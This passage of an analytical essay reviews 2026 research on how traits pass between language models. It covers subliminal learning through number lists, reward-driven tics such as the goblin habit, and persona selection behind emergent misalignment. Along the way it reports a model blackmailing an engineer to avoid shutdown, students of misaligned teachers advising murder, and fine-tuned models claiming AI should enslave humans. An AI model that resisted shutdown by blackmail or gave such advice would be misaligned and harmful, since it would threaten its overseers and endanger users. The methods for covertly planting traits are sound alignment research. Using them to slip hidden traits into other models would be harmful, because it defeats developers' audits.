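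Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured part of that gap in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one test, a model finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail him. Extra training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so this looks more like a value than a memorised rule. However, the models answered somewhat differently when the researchers asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that they had partly learned facts about a character without fully taking on the character.

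In these cases we can at least read the data and see what they are about. Transfer is harder to spot in subliminal learning, where the data never mention the trait.

### Persistence

To persist across models, a trait has to survive several rounds in which each model learns from the previous model's output, with no fresh supply of the original data. Tice and Kutasov both report persistent effects, but they mean that one model keeps a trait through the later stages of its own training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This difference matters to a developer, but it doesn't show what a second model would learn from the first.

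Repeated transfer is easy to mistake for persistence. If Anthropic used its constitution to train five successive versions of Claude, and all five are honest, honesty may have transferred five times from the same document. Similarly, a congregation that reads a prayer from a printed book every week may say the same words for a century without anybody having learned them from hearing others say them. To find out whether honesty persists, Anthropic would have to stop using the constitution after the first model and train each later one only on its predecessor's output.

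*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, claims that AI behaviour can persist through training data. Its example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and this text became available as training data. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, now easily fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

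The later models may well have learned this from text about Sydney. But they could also have learned it from older fiction about unstable computers, which was presumably in the training data for Bing's model too. Or the prompt may supply a hint that the model completes from what it already learned, as people do with a five-pointed star. To tell these explanations apart, we'd need to compare models trained with and without text about Sydney. If Sydney's transcripts did matter, that would show one step, from text produced in 2023 to a later model, but not a chain of models each learning the persona from the one before.

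### Amplification

To count as amplified, a trait must be stronger in later models than in the first model that acquired it, by more than measurement noise. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their predecessors' text and scored traits from 1 to 100. They counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification. This was rare, and traits mostly held steady or faded.

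OpenAI has reported amplification in its own products. Its *Where the goblins came from* describes a habit of using goblins as metaphors that became hard to miss "across model generations". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the problem to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had nearly eighty times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

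The cause was a reward signal used to train that personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. OpenAI dropped both the personality and the signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

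The models' habit of mentioning goblins grew, but that alone doesn't show that they were learning it from one another's text. A faulty reward applied to each new model could also have caused the growth. OpenAI thinks later training can spread a rewarded tic, "especially if those outputs are reused" as training data. Its researchers could measure how much reuse contributed by keeping the reward and removing mentions of goblins from the reused text.

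### Selection for spreading

The remaining claim is true only if variants compete. Some texts must have a feature that others lack, the feature must help those texts get into later training sets, and the models trained on them must reproduce it. Only this claim is memetic in the strict sense, because memetics was supposed to explain culture by natural selection among memes. A single student can learn a trait from a single teacher, keep it and exaggerate it without competition between variants.

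The goblins may be a small example. If developers keep high-scoring answers as training data, and the word "goblin" raises an answer's score, then some answers get copied because they contain the word. OpenAI would be selecting as a breeder does, but accidentally, since it didn't know what it was rewarding. Marks and colleagues use "persona selection" to mean something quite different, that post-training favours one of the characters a model can already play.

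Kulveit and colleagues make the much broader claim that once AI systems create, spread and choose cultural works, they may favour works with "ease of transmission by AIs". This goes beyond transfer, because it implies that if people like two stories equally, the one that language models more readily understand and repeat will spread faster. Their early example, Sydney, is even weaker evidence of selection than of persistence. People spread the transcripts because they found them alarming or funny, so to credit Sydney's success to ease of transmission by AIs, we'd have to show that models reproduced it more readily than other personas that got as much publicity.

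*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) builds on this work. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo's concerns include chatbots that replace friends and mentors, and recommendation systems that decide what people see. Because people who have been captured won't complain, Sahoo proposes an index to track the process. It combines the human share of cultural production and of decisions about what to distribute, the share of social interaction that takes place between humans, and the diversity of what AI produces.

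Such an index could be useful, but it mostly measures who does the selecting. If AI curators picked songs at random, the human share of selection would fall to zero, even though no song would have spread because of its features. Sahoo also writes that the evolutionary view of culture "has predictive purchase", and gives the example that customs which harm people tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. That idea comes from Boyd and Richerson's theory and doesn't depend on memes. The estimates from New Guinea also suggest that such competition between groups takes centuries. Sahoo's formal results don't provide a prediction either, and Sahoo says they are not "empirical claims". One of them is that a new kind of AI product causes no cultural disempowerment while regulators forbid anyone to deploy it.

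Whether AI has taken over the selecting is disputed, at least for language. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) extends the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of a language as a pool of competing variants from which speakers choose. On this view, language models change which words and constructions people come across, but people still decide which to adopt. This seems right for now, and it leaves AI a fairly large role, since people can't adopt words they never come across.

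The claim that most openly uses the language of memes is about a model's long-term memory rather than training data in the usual sense. In a 2025 post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a disposition at odds with what developers want could start out rare and become common through this memory. This would be selection for spreading if the disposition affected what went into the memory, so that later copies of the model were more likely to pick it up. Redwood Research calls the risk "currently speculative" and admits that there are no clear examples. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas can also spread between AI agents through messages and files, and judged the risk "real but currently limited".

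### Common for other reasons

A variant can also become common by chance, without any feature that helps it spread. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each round of text is a random sample from a program fitted to the previous round. A word that makes up a share *p* of the text will be absent from a new batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words therefore has about a 30% chance of being absent from a batch of 120,000. If that happens and the batch replaces all the old text, the word is lost permanently.

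Luck can also make a word universal. In Riis's model, a word's expected share stays the same from round to round. Suppose two spellings of a word compete, one starts with 5% of the uses, and each round replaces all the text. Eventually one spelling will disappear. The rarer spelling's expected share is still 5%, so it must be the survivor in 5% of cases. Somebody who looked only at those cases would see a rare spelling replace a common one and might assume it had some advantage.

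A trait can also spread by being attached to something successful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a second process of selection, in which people choose among AI models by giving feedback during training or by favouring some commercial or open-source models over others. If a model becomes popular because it is cheap, its verbal habits will turn up in more web pages and so in more training sets. A gene can likewise become common because it sits near a useful one, which geneticists call hitchhiking.

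### Does "memetic" add a prediction?

We can test whether "spreads memetically" adds anything to a claim by replacing it with "is learned from data" and asking whether we'd expect to observe anything different. We wouldn't for the experiments by Tice and Kutasov or for Anthropic's use of its constitution. The researchers chose the documents and decided how many to include, so none was included for being good at getting copied. The replacement makes no difference for Sydney either, unless somebody shows that its features got it into more training data than other personas.

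The word does add something when the number of copies depends on the trait. If the memetic explanation of the flattering replies is right, flattery will stop growing when developers train each model on a random sample of everything its predecessor wrote, including the replies that users never posted. If the models are instead exaggerating what they read, flattery will keep growing. Either result is consistent with saying that the models learned flattery from data.

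Even an explicitly memetic model can leave this prediction out. *Cognition spaces* (2026) contains equations for phrases and stories that spread among both people and language models. Apart from changes caused by mutation, a meme's share *x* grows at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is its fitness, defined as transmissibility, and *f̄* is the average fitness of all memes. This is the "Auld Lang Syne" formula in continuous form. It has the same weakness as the old explanations of hell fire, because the model provides no way to measure *f* before the meme spreads. The model's assumption that language models forget old material more slowly than people do is more promising. Researchers could test it by checking whether language models keep using a catchphrase after people have dropped it, though the result would be evidence about memory, not about what makes a phrase catch on.

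## Can training data pass on a trait it never mentions?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through data that don't mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported it with the example of a model that came to favour owls after training only on lists of numbers. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

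### Owls in the numbers

The researchers start with two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and a program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists without the system prompt, so the word "owl" never appears in the fine-tuning data. Then they ask the student dozens of questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word".

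The published version used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The 12% comes from the most important control, a student trained on number lists that the same model wrote without the system prompt. The researchers included it because training on any list of numbers might change which animals a model names. The only planned difference between the two students was whether their teacher had the system prompt.

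Sperber might have pointed out that the student already had information about owls, much as someone who catches a laugh already knows how to laugh. The lists don't supply that information, but they do affect which animal the student picks, since teachers that favour other animals push their students towards those instead. The likeness in the choice of animal therefore seems to come from the source, which is what Sperber required of a copy.

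Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems. They also used a teacher that had become harmful in many situations after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Its students still gave some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. One student told a user who was fed up with a husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep" (Live Science). This experiment comes closest to transmitting a value. But *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the misalignment effects as modest and diffuse, because students became generally worse without acquiring any specific disposition.

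Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed any reference to the trait. They read many examples themselves and asked other language models to find hidden traits in the data, but neither method worked. Better evidence is that lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. If the lists contained a disguised reference to owls, Qwen should have been able to pick it up too. Shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroys the effect, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) interprets as a sign that the signal has no ordinary meaning.

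The worry is more serious when the teacher writes prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher that favours a particular country, religion or politician answers everyday requests, and its data can affect students from other model families. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that about one in 200 filtered answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, students in one set-up named Catholicism about half as often, so part of that effect came from hints a careful reader could find.

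### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the student should be a copy of the teacher's model. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

In a simplified version of the argument, let *d* be the small change that turned the shared starting weights into the teacher's weights. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student's training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step points along *J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by *d*, entry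 by entry, and add up the results. This gives |*Jd*|², the squared size of the difference in outputs, which can't be negative. So this first step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, both set to 0. The model's liking for owls is 2*u* + *v*, and its tendency to write some number is *u* − *v*. To make the teacher like owls, we set its *u* to 0.2 and its *v* to 0.1. Its liking for owls rises to 0.5, and its number tendency rises to 0.1. The student learns only to match the number tendency, which it does most directly by moving to *u* = 0.05 and *v* = −0.05. Its liking for owls is now 0.05, although nobody trained it on owls. If the student were a different model whose number tendency was *v* − *u*, it would match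 the 0.1 by moving to *u* = −0.05 and *v* = 0.05, and its liking for owls would fall to −0.05.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image-recognition network. The network takes an image and produces thirteen outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. The researchers train a teacher to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The ghost outputs also change, because they depend on the same inner layers. The researchers then train a student with the same starting weights to reproduce only the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

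The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the pull towards the teacher's skill in the digit network stayed weak but consistently positive throughout training, and that it helped cause the result.

The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between different models. Feng and colleagues trained two students on a million lists generated by a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student built on Llama, Meta's model, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models that shared neither starting weights nor training text, and between models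 of different sizes and architectures. Shared weights therefore seem to help a lot, but the early claim that transfer requires them was too strong.

### What carries the signal?

The theorem doesn't explain which feature of the lists makes a student say "owl" in particular. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A language model computes scores for a huge number of possible next tokens from far fewer internal numbers, so it can't adjust every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the score of, for example, "087". On this account, a teacher that favors owls writes "087" slightly too often, the student learns to do the same, and the student's score for "owl" rises as a side effect.

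This predicts that telling a model to love "087" will make it favour owls, and doing so can have that effect. It also predicts that lists without entangled numbers won't pass on the trait, but Schrodi and colleagues found that they still do. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) showed that entanglement can cause transfer in a purpose-built set-up, but found only a small effect for preferences carried by number lists. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four meanings of "entangled", including that two tokens become likely together and that the model stores them in similar ways. Evidence for one meaning doesn't establish the others.

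Schrodi and colleagues proposed divergence tokens instead, the tokens at which teachers with different favourite animals would write different things. After "12, 14, 16", almost any teacher writes "18", so that token carries no information about the teacher's favourite animal. Elsewhere, several numbers are about equally likely, and the system prompt can determine which one the teacher writes. If divergence tokens carry the trait, a student trained only on them should still acquire it, and a student trained without them should acquire less of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that both predictions held and that the top five tokens in a sequence account for about two-thirds of the measured owl signal.

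*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) also found that removing divergence tokens was the most effective filter for most of the animals and models it tested. But finding these tokens requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for may not have those other teachers.

Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how learning those tokens changes a student's favourite animal. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers can add to the activations to make the model behave a certain way, such as talking about cats. Blank and colleagues found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference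 between the teacher's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt.

They think the prompt works roughly as if somebody had added this vector. The vector changes what the teacher would say about cats and also, in ways specific to that model, which numbers it writes. The student is trained only to predict the numbers, but the easiest way to do that is to learn a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. A different model would need a different vector to produce the same numbers, which would explain why transfer between models is so weak.

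They tested this on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the cat prompt, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector to an ordinary model, its lists still passed on the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along its learned vector removed more than half of the trait. They acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain everything.

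Their account also predicts which animals will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked on an untrained model, the more students tended to acquire the preference for that animal (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't work at all, and none of those four preferences transferred. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model with different training settings, so the prediction as originally tested was wrong about at least two animals. It might still hold with a better way of finding the vectors.

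Morgulis and Hewitt found more direct support. They biased teachers by adding a vector instead of a prompt, and the students' activations shifted in a similar direction, mostly in the layers where the vector had been added to the teacher. They also recovered a close match to the original vector from the lists of numbers alone. This shows that such lists can encode a vector in surprising detail, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary system prompt works the same way.

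*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several of these ideas on the same student models. A measure based on steering correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the kind of trait and training. Most correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens were close to zero. The steering account seems to be the best supported for language models, but it doesn't explain the digit network, where there is no prompt and the effect is much less sensitive to the training method.

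### Does the same trait arrive?

Most of these experiments use teachers that love something, so they can't show whether the student acquires the love or only the topic. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) added teachers that hate cats. When asked which animal they love, students of cat-lovers named cats in 42% of answers and students of cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made almost no difference for cats, but it made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-lovers named as their favourite in 65% of answers and students of crimson-haters in 3%.

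This makes it harder to generalize from animals to values. If honesty transferred the way cats did, training on an honest teacher's numbers might make a student mention honesty more often without making it more honest.

Students can also end up with a neighbouring trait. Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers became in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's likelihood of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it was often a similar one. By the standards of memetics, this is poor copying fidelity. It looks a little like cultural attraction, as when people who see a wobbly star draw a tidy one.

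### Other models and other kinds of data

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal test with the original code. It confirmed the effect in Qwen and found a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in the European model Ministral. The largest effects involved politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

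They also wrongly expected lists of single digits to carry less of the trait than lists of three-digit numbers, because single digits leave less room to hide anything. The single-digit lists carried more. They also found that training on the animal lists damaged Qwen's answers in general, so that only about half named an animal as requested. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem, with many of their student models giving "Qwen" as their favourite animal. They recommend also counting how often the animal appears in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a short story.

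Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4.1 nano teachers paraphrase ordinary sentences about things like microscopes and software, and discarded any paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful. Among students trained on the rest, the preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than among students of a neutral teacher, and the preference for eagles was 11 points higher. Elephants and wolves gained about two points each, and the gain for owls was too uncertain to count.

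Gisler and colleagues then had teacher models that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a claim that dolphins are bullies. The student models still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so exposure to text about dolphins doesn't explain the change. This result is more worrying than the one with numbers because developers already use rephrased web pages for pre-training. But the researchers fine-tuned a student on text from its own model, and we don't know how much of the effect would survive in a much larger mixture of text from many sources.

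In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the teacher's text altogether. Their student model wrote lists of numbers or made-up words and was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a judge model with a preference for one animal. They compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair, they excluded two as invalid and found clear transfer of the preference in 17. When they removed the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

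The effects were tiny. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and students usually still chose the same animal when asked. Kim and Choi report that judges that prefer rude or harsh answers can also influence a student in this way, which matters more because developers often use language models as judges.

### Is the effect an artifact?

Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter changes a table of weights *W* to *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table, *A* is a short, wide one and *α* sets the size of the change. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000. A higher rank lets training change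 the model in more ways, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights directly.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Cat preferences peaked at rank 8, and eagle, owl and wolf preferences peaked around 32 or 64. Dolphin preferences did not transfer at any rank, and full fine-tuning removed the effect for every animal.

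They also found that transfer depended heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows how often students of teachers that favored wolves did so after training with a rank-32 adapter.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
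|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| none | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A student model trained and tested with a line calling it "Qwen" mentions wolves half the time, but most of that preference disappears when the line is removed from the test. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen". A value should hold more consistently across situations than these preferences do.

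Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the peak at middle ranks appeared because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for every rank, while small adapters need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the most. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

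Training repeatedly on a small set of lists passed on the teacher's bias much less effectively than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a few thousand lists, so it doesn't have to learn what they have in common. With half a million lists, they suggest, learning the teacher's bias is simpler than memorising them all. Consistent with this explanation, penalties that discourage large changes to the weights made the transfer stronger, although developers might have hoped they would block hidden traits.

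Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely pick the one that makes the student best at predicting lists it hasn't seen. When Feng and colleagues did this, cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. Their main results are therefore better evidence that transfer can happen than that it usually will.

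The theorem counts against calling the effect an "artifact", because it applies to ordinary training and doesn't depend on adapters. But it guarantees only the direction of a training step, so an effect too small to notice after full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists would be compatible with both the theorem and Nief and colleagues' results.

The results from closed models don't settle the matter, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It may well use adapters, in which case the 60% for GPT-4.1 and the 19 points for dolphins would be compatible with the artifact view. The September reproduction doesn't settle it either, because van der Weijden and colleagues used rank-8 adapters throughout. The relevant evidence comes from full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues got transfer with enough data, Morgulis and Hewitt got it with steered teachers, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning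 Through Pretraining* also reports that adapters aren't necessary.

So it is wrong to call the effect an "artifact" if that means it needs an adapter. Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, and their finding about system prompts doesn't depend on the dispute over ranks. Even if only adapters had shown the effect, it would still matter in practice, because many companies and hobbyists fine-tune models with them.

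### The contrast with memetics

By June 2026, eleven months after the first report, researchers had explained subliminal learning in terms of entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors. Nief and colleagues had called it an artifact. Memeticists, by contrast, were still looking for a distinctive prediction after four decades.

The researchers could make progress through their disagreements because they shared a clear definition of the question. They knew which model wrote the lists, what the student saw and which control student to compare it with. This let others find mistakes, such as the single learning rate and the frogs that were not supposed to transfer. They also published many failures, including Ministral, the owl paraphrases and most of Kim and Choi's combinations.

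The comparison is a little unfair to memeticists. Nobody can raise the same child twice and change one sentence the child hears, while a fine-tuning experiment on a small model is quick and cheap. Still, memeticists could have run transmission chains like those psychologists used, and mostly didn't.

Subliminal learning also gives memetics little support. As in the other training experiments, the researchers decide how much gets copied, and there is no obvious unit of copying. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance. Whatever the student learns is spread thinly over thousands of lists, and the researchers could measure the result without first deciding whether the meme was a number, a list or the whole dataset.

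## Is a persona a measurable thing in a model, or a label added afterwards?

A model could pick up a single trait, such as a liking for owls, without changing in any other way. People who worry about values spreading through training data are usually concerned with a whole character, whose traits arrive together. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model to explain how this could happen. If they are right, a persona is a real structure inside a language model, and researchers can use it to predict what training will do. But "persona" could also turn out to be like "memeplex", a name for traits that happened to occur together.

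### What sort of character would write this?

On this account, a model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training provides evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example pairs a question with the Assistant's answer, which shifts weight toward characters who would probably give that answer and away from those who probably wouldn't.

This leads to a rule for predicting how a model will generalize to situations its training didn't cover. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would give this answer to this question, and we expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues mention a model that researchers had trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The bird names are connected to the number of states only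 through the speaker, since a person who used those names would probably have been living at that time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant is 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. An honest Assistant would leave a security hole in 5% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of Assistant would have supplied it, so the odds would not change.

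Suppose the calculation also includes a careless programmer, who means no harm but leaves security holes as often as the malicious one, and who starts out nine times as likely. However many insecure programs we add, carelessness stays nine times as likely as malice. Whether the rule predicts a malicious or a careless persona therefore depends on the starting weights, and nobody has a standard way to measure those, just as memeticists had no standard way to measure fitness.

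### From insecure code to enslaving humans

The main evidence for the rule is emergent misalignment from insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the data was code with a security hole, given without comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also included violent or illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

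They used eight such questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a list of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

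The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for security holes, for example for teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The persona selection model predicts this result, since a decent teacher would write the same code. The result is hard to explain if the code itself causes the misalignment. Researchers now change training prompts in this way to keep bad behaviour from generalizing, a method called inoculation prompting.

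Later work has mostly reproduced the effect, but not always the difference between insecure code and the control. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on insecure code made four models from OpenAI and Alibaba less aligned. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100, while a version trained on secure code stayed at 94. Betley and colleagues also got the effect in a base model, so it can't just be a side effect of post-training. But when Nadaf trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code framed as educational. These rates are low enough that this is weak evidence against the rule, but the contrast that best supports the rule apparently doesn't appear in every model.

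It is also unclear how much these experiments tell us about ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that nobody trains a real assistant on a single narrow dataset, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested such mixtures on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took three-quarters. The misalignment was also easy to undo, since about 120 examples of secure code brought the model's score down to 0.1%.

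### Looking for the character inside the model

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model contains anything that corresponds to a persona. We would want to locate the persona in the model before the behaviour appears, change it, and see the behaviour change as a result. Memeticists never had anything they could test this way, because they couldn't agree on whether a meme was in people's heads or in what they wrote.

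Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pre-training and got 2.1 million features. Then they compared GPT-4o before and after various kinds of harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see which ones made its answers misaligned.

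The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm, which suggests the model had partly learned to imitate somebody joking.

In this case the name was a label added afterwards, since the researchers chose it after reading the passages. They had also chosen the feature because it caused misalignment, so that effect is no surprise. Two other results are more convincing evidence that the persona is measurable. The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though tests of the model's answers found no misalignment at that level. The toxic persona also came in the top 100 when the researchers ranked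 features by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without using any misalignment tests.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used similar methods on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the bad characters come from human writing, but such a search can't show that a model trained without those stories would lack the feature.

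### Starting from the character instead

In 2025, Chen and colleagues started with a trait, such as evil or flattery, and computed a steering vector for it from prompts that asked for the trait and prompts that asked for its opposite. They call this a persona vector. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors account for changes in character from both prompting and training.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these vectors form, using copies of the open model OLMo-3 saved at 17 points in pre-training. Early copies can't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training still made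 the finished assistant more evil or more flattering when added to it.

This supports the claim that post-training draws on characters already in the model. However, the earliest vectors pointed in a different direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Traits also formed at different times, with evil nearly at full strength early on and humour barely emerging by the end.

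To map the whole range of characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the average activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. The paper's Assistant Axis is a closely related direction, from the average role to the default Assistant.

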